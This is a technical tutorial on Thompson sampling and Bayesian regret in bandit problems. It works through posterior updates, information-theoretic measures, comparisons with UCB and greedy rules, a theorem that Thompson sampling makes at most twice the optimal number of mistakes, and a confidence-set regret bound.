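# Posterior Sampling and Information-Ratio Bounds on Bayesian Regret

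## Bandits, priors and the two meanings of regret

Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, is a method for making repeated decisions when the learner does not yet know how its environment responds to its actions. The learner keeps a probability distribution over hypotheses about the environment. Before each decision, it draws one hypothesis from that distribution and takes the action that would be best if the hypothesis were true. It then updates the distribution based on what it observes.

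William R. Thompson proposed posterior sampling in 1933. According to Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms*, he was concerned with medical trials, where a fixed allocation keeps giving patients the worse drug after the data have begun to suggest that it is worse. Academics mostly ignored the method for about 75 years. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) dates its revival to experiments in 2010 and 2011 in which it beat the best existing algorithms. Microsoft, Google and LinkedIn have since used it. Theorists have tried to explain why it works so well, mostly by proving bounds on *regret*, the reward a learner loses because it has to learn. Some theoretical work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, has adopted both the method and the bounds.

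### The bandit problem

The simplest setting is the K-armed bandit. The name goes back to the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush studied how mice learn which end of a T-shaped maze holds food. To run the experiment on people, they had a machine built with two levers, each with its own unknown payoff distribution. The name "two-armed bandit" was a play on "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine.

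There are $K$ actions, or arms, and $T$ rounds. In round $t$ the learner pulls an arm $A_t$ and receives a reward $R_t$. Write $\theta$ for the environment, meaning the full list of reward distributions, one per arm, and $\mu_a(\theta)$ for the mean reward of arm $a$. The environment stays fixed for all $T$ rounds, and given $\theta$ the rewards are independent from one round to the next. The learner sees only the reward of the arm it pulled. What it has to go on in round $t$ is the history

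$$h_t = (A_1, R_1, \ldots, A_{t-1}, R_{t-1}),$$

and a policy $\pi$ is a rule that turns each history into a probability distribution over arms.

Lattimore and Szepesvári illustrate the difficulty with a player who has pulled each of two levers five times. The left lever paid out twice and the right one once, and ten pulls remain. The player must decide whether to stay with the left lever or try the right one again in case its record was bad luck. The best choice depends not only on the results so far but also on what the player thought possible before the first pull.

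A *prior* $\rho$ makes that explicit: it is a probability distribution over environments, fixed before any data arrive. Bayes' rule turns the prior and the history into the *posterior*,

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\rho(\theta)\prod_{s<t} p_\theta(R_s \mid A_s)}{\sum_{\theta'} \rho(\theta')\prod_{s<t} p_{\theta'}(R_s \mid A_s)},$$

where $p_\theta(r \mid a)$ is the probability that arm $a$ pays $r$ in environment $\theta$. The policy does not appear in this formula. Its action probabilities depend on the history but not on $\theta$, so they cancel, and two learners who reach the same history by different rules hold the same posterior.

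A simple example has two arms, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0. In case 1, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and arm 2 with probability 0.4. In case 2, these probabilities are swapped. Each case has prior probability 1/2. *A Central Limit Theorem, Loss Aversion and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) traces problems like this, about "which arm is which", to Bradt, Johnson and Karlin in 1956. Kobzar and Kohn (2022), in *A PDE-Based Analysis of the Symmetric Two-Armed Bernoulli Bandit*, study the version with means $(1+\epsilon)/2$ and $(1-\epsilon)/2$, which gives this example when $\epsilon = 0.2$.

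A success on arm 1 is 1.5 times as likely in case 1 as in case 2, and so is a failure on arm 2. Either one multiplies the odds of case 1 by 1.5, while a failure on arm 1 or a success on arm 2 divides them by 1.5. If $n$ is the number of outcomes of the first kind minus the number of the second, the odds of case 1 are $1.5^n$. One success on arm 1 raises the probability of case 1 from 0.5 to 0.6. The lever data above, with left as arm 1, give $n = 2$, odds of 2.25 and a posterior probability of about 0.69.

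This example keeps the arithmetic simple, but it is a poor test of exploration. A learner usually has to explore, accepting a lower expected reward now for information it can use later. Here, as Kobzar and Kohn point out, the two arms are equally informative, so the learner gains nothing by pulling the arm that looks worse. The best policy is to pull the arm with the higher posterior probability of being the good one.

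### Adding states

Pulls of a bandit arm have no after-effects. A finite Markov decision process (MDP) adds them. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a transition distribution $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for the next state, and a reward $r(s,a)$. A policy now chooses actions according to the current state and, when time is limited, the number of steps left. In the episodic version, which Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, set out among several others, interaction comes in episodes of $H$ steps, and the value function of a policy is its expected total reward from a given starting state:

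$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} r(s_h, a_h) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) use an online shop as their example in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*. The state includes the contents of the customer's cart, the action is the product to suggest next, and the episode ends at checkout. If every visit ended after one suggestion, and the shop knew nothing about its visitors, the problem would be a bandit again. A prior over MDPs is a distribution over the unknown transitions and rewards. The regret of an episode is the optimal policy's value at the starting state minus the value of the policy the learner followed.

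### Regret in one environment, and regret on average

Fix an environment $\theta$ and let $\mu^*(\theta) = \max_a \mu_a(\theta)$ be the mean of its best arm. The regret of policy $\pi$ over $T$ rounds is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T(\pi, \theta) = T\mu^*(\theta) - \mathbb{E}^\pi_\theta\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t\Big].$$

The expectation is over the random payoffs and any randomness in the policy's choices, with the environment $\theta$ held fixed. This is *frequentist* regret, and a worst-case bound on it is one that holds for every $\theta$ in some class.

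*Bayesian* regret averages the same quantity under the prior:

$$\mathrm{BR}_T(\pi, \rho) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \rho}\big[\mathrm{Reg}_T(\pi, \theta)\big].$$

The environment is now random too. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues stress that the best arm is also random, since it depends on $\theta$. The information-theoretic proofs track the uncertainty about this optimal arm, written $A^*$.

In the two-arm example, pulling the wrong arm costs $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ in expectation. For three policies that ignore their data the regrets are:

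| Policy | Case 1 | Case 2 | Average under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always arm 1 | $0$ | $0.2T$ | $0.1T$ |
| Always arm 2 | $0.2T$ | $0$ | $0.1T$ |
| A fair coin each round | $0.1T$ | $0.1T$ | $0.1T$ |

Over 1,000 rounds, always playing arm 1 loses nothing in case 1, 200 in case 2 and 100 on average. All three policies have the same Bayesian regret, although their worst-case regrets differ by a factor of two.

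A learner could do better by pulling whichever arm the posterior favours and tossing a coin when $n = 0$. The count $n$ is then a random walk that steps in the correct direction with probability 0.6. Over an unlimited horizon, the walk spends an expected 5 rounds at zero and 10 on the wrong side of it. The learner therefore makes $5/2 + 10 = 12.5$ wrong pulls on average, for an expected total regret of $12.5 \times 0.2 = 2.5$ in either case. Over any finite horizon, the expected regret is lower. No policy can reduce it to zero, because the first pull is a guess and adds 0.1 on average.

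Some authors define "regret" slightly differently. Kobzar and Kohn reserve the word for the shortfall against whichever arm turned out to have paid more over the realised rounds, and call the version defined above *pseudoregret*. The hindsight version is never smaller, since the arm that paid more may have done so by luck. The difference is modest. At the gaps that are hardest for the learner, which shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, they find best achievable values of about $0.286\sqrt{T}$ for the hindsight version and $0.265\sqrt{T}$ for pseudoregret.

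Given a prior, finding the policy with the smallest Bayesian regret is a well-defined optimisation problem, which *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2013) calls merely computational. The computation is usually intractable because it has to consider every posterior that future data might produce. John Gittins found an exception in the 1970s. If the arms are independent under the prior and future rewards are discounted, the optimal policy computes one number per arm and pulls the arm with the largest. Thompson sampling does not look ahead, and comparing its Bayesian regret with the minimum shows how much expected reward it loses as a result.

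### What the average assumes

A Bayesian regret bound assumes that the environment is drawn from the learner's prior. In *Finite-Time Logarithmic Bayes Regret Upper Bounds* (2023), the learner receives the prior as side information at the start, and *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) also assumes that the environment comes from a known prior. The prior $\rho$ is therefore both the learner's initial belief and the distribution over which the bound averages regret.

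The learner's prior can differ from how often each case actually occurs. Suppose the learner in the two-arm example believes the cases are equally likely, but case 2 comes up nine times in ten. Always playing arm 1 then loses $0.18T$ on average. The earlier figure of $0.1T$ is correct for a population of problems in which the two cases are equally common.

*A Bayesian Approach to Learning Bandit Structure in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) notes that a worst-case (frequentist) regret bound is also a Bayesian one, since a bound that holds for every environment holds for any average over them. A Bayesian bound generally does not imply a worst-case one, and determining how much it implies about a single environment takes separate work.

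Ghavamzadeh and colleagues distinguish Bayesian algorithms from Bayesian guarantees. Thompson sampling, for example, uses a prior to choose its actions, but an analyst can still measure its regret in one fixed environment.

### Measuring what an observation reveals

We also need to measure how much information a reward gives the learner about which arm is best, and for this we use five tools from information theory. All logarithms are natural, so the unit of information is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits.

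**Entropy** measures uncertainty. For a random variable $X$ with finitely many values,

$$\mathbb{H}(X) = -\sum_x \Pr(X = x)\log \Pr(X = x).$$

The entropy $\mathbb{H}(X)$ is zero when $X$ is certain, and at most $\log m$ when $X$ has $m$ possible values. At the start of the two-arm example, the optimal arm $A^*$ is equally likely to be either one, so $\mathbb{H}(A^*) = \log 2 \approx 0.693$. After one pull, the posterior probability of being optimal is 0.6 for one arm and 0.4 for the other, and the entropy is about 0.673.

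**Kullback–Leibler divergence** measures how far one distribution $P$ is from another, $Q$:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. For an arm that gives a reward with probability 0.6 against one that gives a reward with probability 0.4, the divergence is $0.2\log 1.5 \approx 0.0811$. The order of the distributions affects the value: the divergence is about 0.0201 for the 0.6 arm against a fair coin and about 0.0204 for the fair coin against the 0.6 arm.

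**Mutual information** is the expected fall in the entropy of one variable on observing another:

$$I(X;Y) = \mathbb{H}(X) - \mathbb{H}(X \mid Y),$$

where $\mathbb{H}(X \mid Y)$ is the entropy of $X$ that remains, on average, once $Y$ is known. The first reward in the example lowers the entropy of $A^*$ from 0.693 to 0.673 whether it is a 1 or a 0, so the mutual information is about 0.0201. That this matches the divergence from a fair coin is no accident. Mutual information also equals

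$$I(X;Y) = \sum_x \Pr(X=x)\, D\big(P(Y \mid X=x) \,\|\, P(Y)\big),$$

and before the learner knows which case it is in, its first reward is a fair coin toss. Russo and Van Roy lean heavily on this second form. It says that an arm is informative about $A^*$ exactly to the extent that its rewards would look different depending on which arm is optimal.

The **chain rule** adds up information over rounds. With $Z_t = (A_t, R_t)$ for the pull and reward of round $t$,

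$$I(A^*; Z_1, \ldots, Z_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(A^*; Z_t \mid Z_1, \ldots, Z_{t-1}).$$

In the example, the second pull contributes about 0.0193 nats, slightly less than the first, and the two together contribute about 0.0395. The total over all rounds cannot exceed $\mathbb{H}(A^*)$, here 0.693, because the learner cannot remove more uncertainty than it started with. This bound limits the total regret of a policy that gives up reward only in rounds where it learns a good deal about the best arm. The *information ratio*, a round's squared expected regret divided by its information gain, quantifies this tradeoff.

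What remains is a link between information and reward, and **Pinsker's inequality** provides it. In the form that Russo and Van Roy use, for any function $g$ whose values span a range of at most 1,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[g] - \mathbb{E}_Q[g] \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D(P \,\|\, Q)}.$$

Two reward distributions with very different means must therefore be easy to tell apart. For the 0.6 arm and a fair coin, the means differ by 0.1, and the bound on that difference is 0.1003.

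Pinsker's inequality is looser over long runs. Each pull in the two-arm example adds 0.0811 to the divergence between the two cases, whichever arm the learner chooses. If a rule identifies the right case with probability 0.99 in both cases, there must be an event whose probability differs by at least 0.98 between them. Pinsker's inequality implies that this takes at least 24 pulls, but the true number is closer to 130.

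## Running Thompson sampling on a bandit

To run Thompson sampling, the learner makes one choice in advance and then repeats four steps in every round.

1. Choose a prior $\rho$ over environments.
2. Sample: draw one environment $\hat\theta_t$ from the current posterior $\rho_t$.
3. Act: pull the arm with the highest mean reward in the sampled environment, $A_t \in \arg\max_a \mu_a(\hat\theta_t)$.
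4. Observe the reward $R_t$.
5. Update the posterior by Bayes' rule and return to step 2.

The learner pulls arm $a$ exactly when $a$ is the best arm in the sampled environment. Since that environment comes from the posterior,

$$\Pr(A_t = a \mid h_t) = \Pr(A^* = a \mid h_t).$$

Thompson sampling selects each arm with the posterior probability that it is the best arm. This property, called *probability matching*, holds because the sampled environment has the same distribution as the true one, given the history. The learner never has to calculate these probabilities, because it only needs to draw one environment from the posterior and play the best arm in that environment.

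### From 1933 to the revival

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) reports that researchers rediscovered Thompson's rule several times during the decades it was neglected. Bandit theory developed from other ideas. Herbert Robbins formulated the problem in 1952. In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Robbins introduced regret and showed that the slowest it can grow is logarithmically in $T$. Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rules, which pull the arm with the highest plausible mean, became popular after 2002.

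Chapelle and Li compared Thompson sampling with UCB in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling* (2011). In simulations with 10 or 100 arms, Thompson sampling had lower regret than UCB, and its regret grew at close to the Lai–Robbins rate. On real advertisements and web pages with simulated clicks, regret was 3.81% for Thompson sampling, 4.14% for the best-tuned UCB rule and 31.95% for random choice. The advantage was larger when feedback arrived late, since Thompson sampling keeps varying its choice while a deterministic rule repeats the same one until new data arrive. Over a million rounds of a simulated news recommender, UCB's regret was 2.65 times that of Thompson sampling with immediate feedback, and 3.82 times with feedback every 1,000 rounds.

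Chapelle and Li suspected that Thompson sampling had been neglected because it lacked theory. In the same year, Agrawal and Goyal (2011) proved the first logarithmic bound on its regret in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*. For two arms whose means differ by $\Delta$, the regret over $T$ rounds is $O(\log T/\Delta + 1/\Delta^3)$. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012) then proved in *Thompson Sampling* that the method is asymptotically optimal for rewards of 0 or 1, which had been an open question since 1933.

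### Two arms with Beta posteriors

Suppose each arm gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise. The usual prior for this probability is a Beta distribution. $\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)$ has density proportional to $x^{\alpha-1}(1-x)^{\beta-1}$ and mean $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and $\mathrm{Beta}(1,1)$ is uniform. In the posterior update, a success adds 1 to the pulled arm's $\alpha$, a failure adds 1 to its $\beta$, and the other arms' parameters stay the same. Belomestny and colleagues describe a simple way to handle a reward $R_t$ between 0 and 1, which is to toss a coin that lands heads with probability $R_t$ and count heads as a success.

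Suppose both arms have a $\mathrm{Beta}(1,1)$ prior. The learner has pulled arm 1 three times, with two successes, and has never pulled arm 2. Arm 1's posterior is now $\mathrm{Beta}(3,2)$, with mean 0.6, and arm 2's is still $\mathrm{Beta}(1,1)$, with mean 0.5.

Thompson sampling draws $X_1$ from $\mathrm{Beta}(3,2)$ and $X_2$ from the uniform distribution, and pulls arm 2 if $X_2 > X_1$. For a given $X_1 = x$ the chance of that is $1-x$, so

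$$\Pr(X_2 > X_1) = \mathbb{E}[1 - X_1] = 1 - \tfrac{3}{5} = 0.4.$$

If the draws are 0.55 and 0.71, the learner pulls arm 2. A success changes arm 2's posterior to $\mathrm{Beta}(2,1)$, and the chance of pulling it next time rises to $1 - \mathbb{E}[X_1^2] = 0.6$. A failure changes it to $\mathrm{Beta}(1,2)$, and the chance falls to $\mathbb{E}[(1-X_1)^2] = 0.2$. The two outcomes are equally likely under the current posterior, so the average chance is still 0.4.

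The draws are possible values of each arm's success probability. Russo and colleagues warn against the common mistake of simulating a reward of 0 or 1 for each arm and comparing those rewards instead.

A greedy rule pulls the arm with the higher posterior mean, here arm 1. If ties go to arm 1, the rule tries arm 2 only if arm 1's mean falls below 0.5. Under the learner's own beliefs, the chance that it never tries arm 2 is exactly one half, and in a quarter of those cases arm 2 is the better arm. Russo and colleagues saw the same failure in 10,000 simulated runs with success probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The greedy rule sometimes got stuck on an inferior arm, while Thompson sampling was almost always pulling the best one by round 1,000.

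The standard fix for greedy choice is *ε-greedy*, which picks an arm uniformly at random in a small fraction $\epsilon$ of rounds. This wastes pulls on arms the data have already ruled out. In another of Russo and colleagues' examples, arm 1 has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 pulls, arm 2 in 400 of 1,000, and arm 3 in 2 of 5. ε-greedy explores arms 2 and 3 equally often, while Thompson sampling pulls the three arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18.

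### The linear-Gaussian version

When arms are independent, pulling one gives information only about that arm, so learning is impractical with millions of arms. In the linear-Gaussian model, pulling one arm can also give information about others. Each arm $a$ has a known feature vector $\phi(a) \in \mathbb{R}^d$ and a mean reward $\phi(a)^\top\theta$, where $\theta$ has prior $N(m_1, \Sigma_1)$. Each observed reward includes Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. In round $t$, the learner does the following:

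1. Draw $\hat\theta_t \sim N(m_t, \Sigma_t)$.
2. Pull $A_t \in \arg\max_a \phi(a)^\top \hat\theta_t$ and observe $R_t$.
3. With $\phi_t = \phi(A_t)$, update

$$\Sigma_{t+1} = \Big(\Sigma_t^{-1} + \tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}\phi_t\phi_t^\top\Big)^{-1}, \qquad m_{t+1} = \Sigma_{t+1}\Big(\Sigma_t^{-1}m_t + \tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}\phi_t R_t\Big).$$

The posterior stays Gaussian, so this is exact. For more complex models such as neural networks, the learner needs an approximate posterior. For example, *Ensemble Sampling* (Lu and Van Roy, 2017) approximates the posterior by maintaining a collection of perturbed models.

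In an example with two arms, the features are $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the prior on $\theta$ is $N(0, I)$, and $\sigma^2 = 1$. The learner pulls the second arm and receives 3. The posterior mean of $\theta$ moves from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, so the expected reward of the second arm is now 2. The expected reward of the first arm has also risen, from 0 to 1, and its variance has fallen from 1 to 2/3, although the learner has never pulled that arm. Thompson sampling next pulls the first arm with probability about 0.11.

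A vaguer prior requires more exploration. For Beta priors, *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that even the optimal policy has higher Bayesian regret when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are lower. In the linear-Gaussian model, the extra regret is mostly a one-off. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) bounds the Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling, up to logarithmic factors, by a term of order $dr\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_1)}$ plus one of order $\sigma d\sqrt{T}$, where $r$ is the maximum length of a feature vector. The width of the prior mainly affects the first term, which does not grow with $\sqrt{T}$.

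### Upper confidence bounds

UCB rules also explore uncertain arms, but they do so by adding a bonus to each estimate. A common version for Beta posteriors pulls the arm with the largest value of

$$\frac{\alpha_a}{\alpha_a+\beta_a} + \sqrt{\frac{1.5\log t}{\alpha_a+\beta_a}}.$$

In round 4 of the Beta example, this gives 1.24 for arm 1 and 1.52 for arm 2, so the rule pulls arm 2 with certainty. Another version, Bayes-UCB, compares upper quantiles of the posteriors. The $1-1/t$ quantile is 0.757 for arm 1 and 0.75 for arm 2, so Bayes-UCB pulls arm 1. Both rules are reasonable, and they disagree because they use different bounds.

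In *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, Russo and Van Roy (2013) see this sensitivity as a main reason to prefer sampling, since good bounds are hard to design for complicated models. Sampling can also be easier to compute. If the actions form a polytope and rewards are linear, step 2 of Thompson sampling is a linear program, whereas maximising the usual upper confidence bound is NP-hard.

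Tuning a UCB rule can close the gap between its regret and Thompson sampling's. Russo and colleagues simulated a recommender that shows users 100 of 1,000 items. Cumulative regret was about 72 for Thompson sampling, 1,223 for a standard UCB rule and 115 for the same rule with its bonus tuned to the problem. With 10 of 50 items, the tuned rule had lower regret than Thompson sampling, 160 compared with 183.

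### Why it is not Bayes-optimal

The Bayes-optimal policy treats the bandit as a Markov decision process whose state is the posterior. Pulling an arm earns its expected reward and moves the learner to a new posterior. If $V_n(\rho)$ is the highest expected total reward from $n$ more pulls, then $V_0 = 0$ and

$$V_n(\rho) = \max_a \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_\rho[\mu_a(\theta)] + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{n-1}(\rho')\big] \Big\},$$

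where $\rho'$ is the posterior after pulling arm $a$ and seeing its reward. Solving this by working backwards from $n=1$ is *dynamic programming*. The second term is the value of what the learner will know. Thompson sampling does not compute it.

For the two Beta arms the first few values are easy to find by hand:

| Pulls left | Start with arm 1 | Start with arm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
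| 2 | 1.200 | 1.133 |
| 4 | 2.467 | 2.433 |

Arm 1 is the right choice in each row, but its lead shrinks as the learner has more pulls left in which to use what it learns about arm 2. Thompson sampling pulls arm 2 with probability 0.4 in every row. With only one pull left, that exploration is pointless and lowers the expected reward by $0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.04$.

Thompson sampling can also over-explore when there is plenty of time. In the earlier example with success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it sometimes pulls the arm less likely to be better and gains no extra information. Its regret approaches about 3.4, while the optimal policy's regret never exceeds 2.5.

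Singhvi, Zou and Bhattacharjee (2026) found a larger-scale version of this in *Exact Bayes Regret and Asymptotic Optimality in High-Dimensional Gaussian Bandits*. In their model, each round offers a fresh random set of options, and the number of rounds grows in proportion to the dimension of $\theta$. Every policy then learns the same amount to leading order, so greedy choice is asymptotically Bayes-optimal, and Thompson sampling has between one and two times the regret of greedy choice.

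The opposite problem is that some useful actions are never the best ones. In an example from Russo and colleagues, $\theta$ is drawn uniformly at random from 1 to $k$. Arm $\theta$ gives a reward of 1, the other arms from 1 to $k$ give 0, and an additional arm 0 gives $1/(2\theta)$. Pulling arm 0 once reveals $\theta$ and adds less than 1 to the regret. Thompson sampling never pulls arm 0, because it is not optimal for any $\theta$, and tries the other arms one at a time. With $k = 100$, Thompson sampling has an expected regret of 49.5. Information-directed sampling, which accounts for what each action reveals, is designed for problems like this.

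How much this matters depends on the objective. The Gittins policy maximises discounted reward, but Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025) point out in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* that it can settle on an inferior arm forever. Its undiscounted regret then grows linearly, while Thompson sampling's grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$ in their setting. Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi use dynamic programming to minimise a different objective, the sum of squared expected regrets. In simulations with one unknown arm and one known arm, the resulting policy had substantially lower ordinary regret than Thompson sampling.

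### At most twice as many mistakes

Thompson sampling makes at most twice as many mistakes in expectation as the optimal policy, where a mistake is any pull of an arm other than the best one, regardless of how much reward it loses. Guha and Munagala (2014), in *Stochastic Regret Minimization via Thompson Sampling*, proved this for two arms, showed that the factor 2 cannot be improved, and conjectured that the same bound holds for any number of arms. Sellke and Valiant (2026) proved the conjecture in July 2026 in *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes*, and they credit the proof to an early version of the AI model GPT-5.6.

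The theorem holds for every horizon $T$, and also under discounting. It requires the learner's prior to be correct and the arms to be independent under it, so that pulling one reveals nothing about another. An arm may change only when the learner pulls it. A best arm must exist, with a fixed rule to break ties, but "best" can be defined by any fixed score, such as the highest mean reward or the lowest variance. The theorem can fail without independence. In the example with the revealing arm, when $k=100$, Thompson sampling makes 49.5 mistakes in expectation, while a policy that starts with arm 0 makes one.

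To see where the factor 2 comes from, let $q_i$ be the posterior probability that arm $i$ is best. The arm Thompson sampling chooses and the true best arm are independent draws from this posterior distribution, so Thompson sampling errs with probability $1-\sum_i q_i^2$. Choosing the arm most likely to be best errs with probability $1-\max_i q_i$, which is at least half as large.

That compares the two rules for a single round, and the hard part is to show that better information cannot give another policy a larger advantage later. Let $L_n$ be the expected mistakes of Thompson sampling over $n$ rounds and $L_n^*$ the minimum. Write $L_{n|i}$ and $L^*_{n|i}$ for the same quantities when the learner first sees one free reward from arm $i$. Then

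$$L_{n+1} = \Big(1-\sum_i q_i^2\Big) + \sum_i q_i L_{n|i}, \qquad L^*_{n+1} \ge \tfrac12\Big(1-\sum_i q_i^2\Big) + \sum_i q_i L^*_{n|i}.$$

If $L_n \le 2L_n^*$ for every posterior, doubling the inequality on the right gives $L_{n+1} \le 2L_{n+1}^*$, and the theorem follows by induction.

To prove that inequality, Sellke and Valiant take any policy for $n+1$ rounds and construct an imitator that has a free reward from arm $i$ but only $n$ rounds. The imitator copies the policy's pulls, but uses the free reward in place of the first pull of arm $i$. If the policy never pulls arm $i$, the imitator skips the last pull. Either way, it drops exactly one pull, so it makes one fewer mistake if that pull was a mistake. It remains to show that, when $i$ is the best arm in an independent sample from the posterior, the dropped pull is a mistake at least half as often as the sampled and true best arms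 differ.

When the sampled and true best arms differ, the sampled best arm, arm $i$, has the higher score half the time, by symmetry. Suppose it does and the dropped pull is not a mistake. Then the policy never pulled arm $i$, because otherwise the dropped pull would have been arm $i$, which is not the true best arm. Swapping the sampled and true versions of every arm the policy never pulled gives an equally likely case, because the arms are independent, and the policy behaves the same way in it. Arm $i$ is now the true best arm, so the dropped pull, which was of another arm, is a mistake. Each case without a mistake therefore corresponds to an equally likely case with one. The swap always leads outside the original half, so no case is counted twice.

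The theorem does not imply that Thompson sampling has at most twice the minimum Bayesian regret. Each mistake counts as 1 whether it lowers expected reward by 0.01 or 0.8, but 100 mistakes of size 0.01 add 1 to regret and 10 of size 0.8 add 8. A policy that minimises regret can accept many small mistakes to avoid a few large ones. If every mistake lowers expected reward by between 0.1 and 0.3, the theorem does bound the regret of Thompson sampling by six times the minimum. Under a Beta prior the reduction can be arbitrarily close to zero, so this argument gives no bound on the ratio.

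## Bounding Bayesian regret with confidence sets

Confidence intervals give a short proof that Thompson sampling has small Bayesian regret, even though the algorithm never computes them. Russo and Van Roy published this proof in 2013. The proof uses probability matching, meaning that the arm the learner pulls, $A_t$, and the best arm, $A^*$, have the same distribution given the history.

### Adding and subtracting an upper bound

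Let $U_t(a)$ be any number for arm $a$ that depends only on the history $h_t$. Once the history is given, $U_t$ is a fixed list of numbers, one per arm. Since $A_t$ and $A^*$ are equally likely to be any given arm,

$$\mathbb{E}[U_t(A_t) \mid h_t] = \mathbb{E}[U_t(A^*) \mid h_t].$$

Adding $U_t(A_t)$ to the regret of round $t$ and subtracting $U_t(A^*)$ therefore makes no difference on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_{A^*}(\theta) - \mu_{A_t}(\theta)] = \mathbb{E}[\mu_{A^*}(\theta) - U_t(A^*)] + \mathbb{E}[U_t(A_t) - \mu_{A_t}(\theta)].$$

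Now suppose $U_t$ is an upper confidence bound, so that an arm's true mean rarely exceeds it. Then $\mu_{A^*}(\theta) - U_t(A^*)$ is rarely positive. The remaining term is the gap between the bound and the true mean of the arm the learner pulled. This gap is large only if the learner is uncertain about that arm, and pulling the arm reduces the uncertainty.

The equation holds for every choice of $U_t$, including silly ones. In round 4 of the earlier Beta example, the posteriors are $\mathrm{Beta}(3,2)$ and $\mathrm{Beta}(1,1)$, and Thompson sampling pulls the arms with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The arm it pulls has an expected mean of $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.56$, and the best arm has an expected mean of 0.70, so the expected regret is 0.14. Here is how three choices of $U_4$ split it:

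| Choice of $U_4$ | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Optimum minus its bound | Bound minus mean at the pulled arm | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean plus bonus | 1.24 | 1.52 | −0.655 | 0.795 | 0.14 |
| Bayes-UCB quantile | 0.757 | 0.75 | −0.054 | 0.194 | 0.14 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0.700 | −0.560 | 0.14 |

To turn the equation into a regret bound, we need a $U_t$ that rarely fails and whose gaps at the pulled arms have a small sum.

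### The proof for K arms

Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The prior can be anything, and the arms may be dependent under it. If the learner has pulled arm $a$ a total of $n \geq 1$ times before round $t$, with average reward $\hat\mu_t(a)$, let

$$U_t(a) = \min\Big\{\hat\mu_t(a) + \sqrt{\tfrac{\log T}{n}},\, 1\Big\}, \qquad L_t(a) = \max\Big\{\hat\mu_t(a) - \sqrt{\tfrac{\log T}{n}},\, 0\Big\}.$$

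For an arm with no pulls yet, let $U_t(a) = 1$ and $L_t(a) = 0$.

All these quantities are between 0 and 1, so a bound that fails adds at most 1 to the regret of the round. The decomposition then gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_{A^*} - \mu_{A_t}] \le \mathbb{E}[U_t(A_t) - L_t(A_t)] + \Pr(\mu_{A^*} > U_t(A^*)) + \Pr(\mu_{A_t} < L_t(A_t)).$$

Hoeffding's inequality shows that the two probabilities are small. The average of $n$ independent rewards falls below its mean by more than $r$ with probability at most $e^{-2nr^2}$, and the same limit holds for exceeding the mean by more than $r$. Setting $r = \sqrt{\log T / n}$ makes this limit $1/T^2$. The number of pulls $n$ is random because the learner chooses arms based on earlier rewards, but it has fewer than $T$ possible values. Summing the limit over these values shows that a given arm's upper bound fails in round $t$ with probability below $1/T$. The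 same is true of its lower bound.

In a fixed environment, $A^*$ is a fixed arm, so $\Pr(\mu_{A^*} > U_t(A^*)) < 1/T$. The pulled arm $A_t$ depends on the data and could be any of the $K$ arms, so we use a union bound over the arms for the lower confidence bound, which gives $\Pr(\mu_{A_t} < L_t(A_t)) < K/T$. Over $T$ rounds, failures add less than $K + 1$ to the regret.

The interval at the pulled arm has width at most 1 on the first pull and at most $2\sqrt{\log T/n}$ after $n$ pulls. If the learner pulls arm $a$ a total of $N_a$ times, the widths for that arm add up to at most

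$$1 + 2\sqrt{\log T}\sum_{n=1}^{N_a - 1}\frac{1}{\sqrt n} \le 1 + 4\sqrt{N_a \log T}.$$

The pulls of all arms add up to $T$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality $\sum_a \sqrt{N_a}$ is largest when every arm gets $T/K$ of them. The sum is then $\sqrt{KT}$. Putting everything together,

$$\mathrm{BR}_T \le 2K + 1 + 4\sqrt{KT\log T}.$$

Russo and Van Roy use a different concentration inequality and get a bound of the same order, $2K + 4\sqrt{KT(2 + 6\log T)}$ when $T > K$. With 10 arms, the bound derived here is about 3,860 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.39 per round. Over a million rounds, it is about 0.047 per round.

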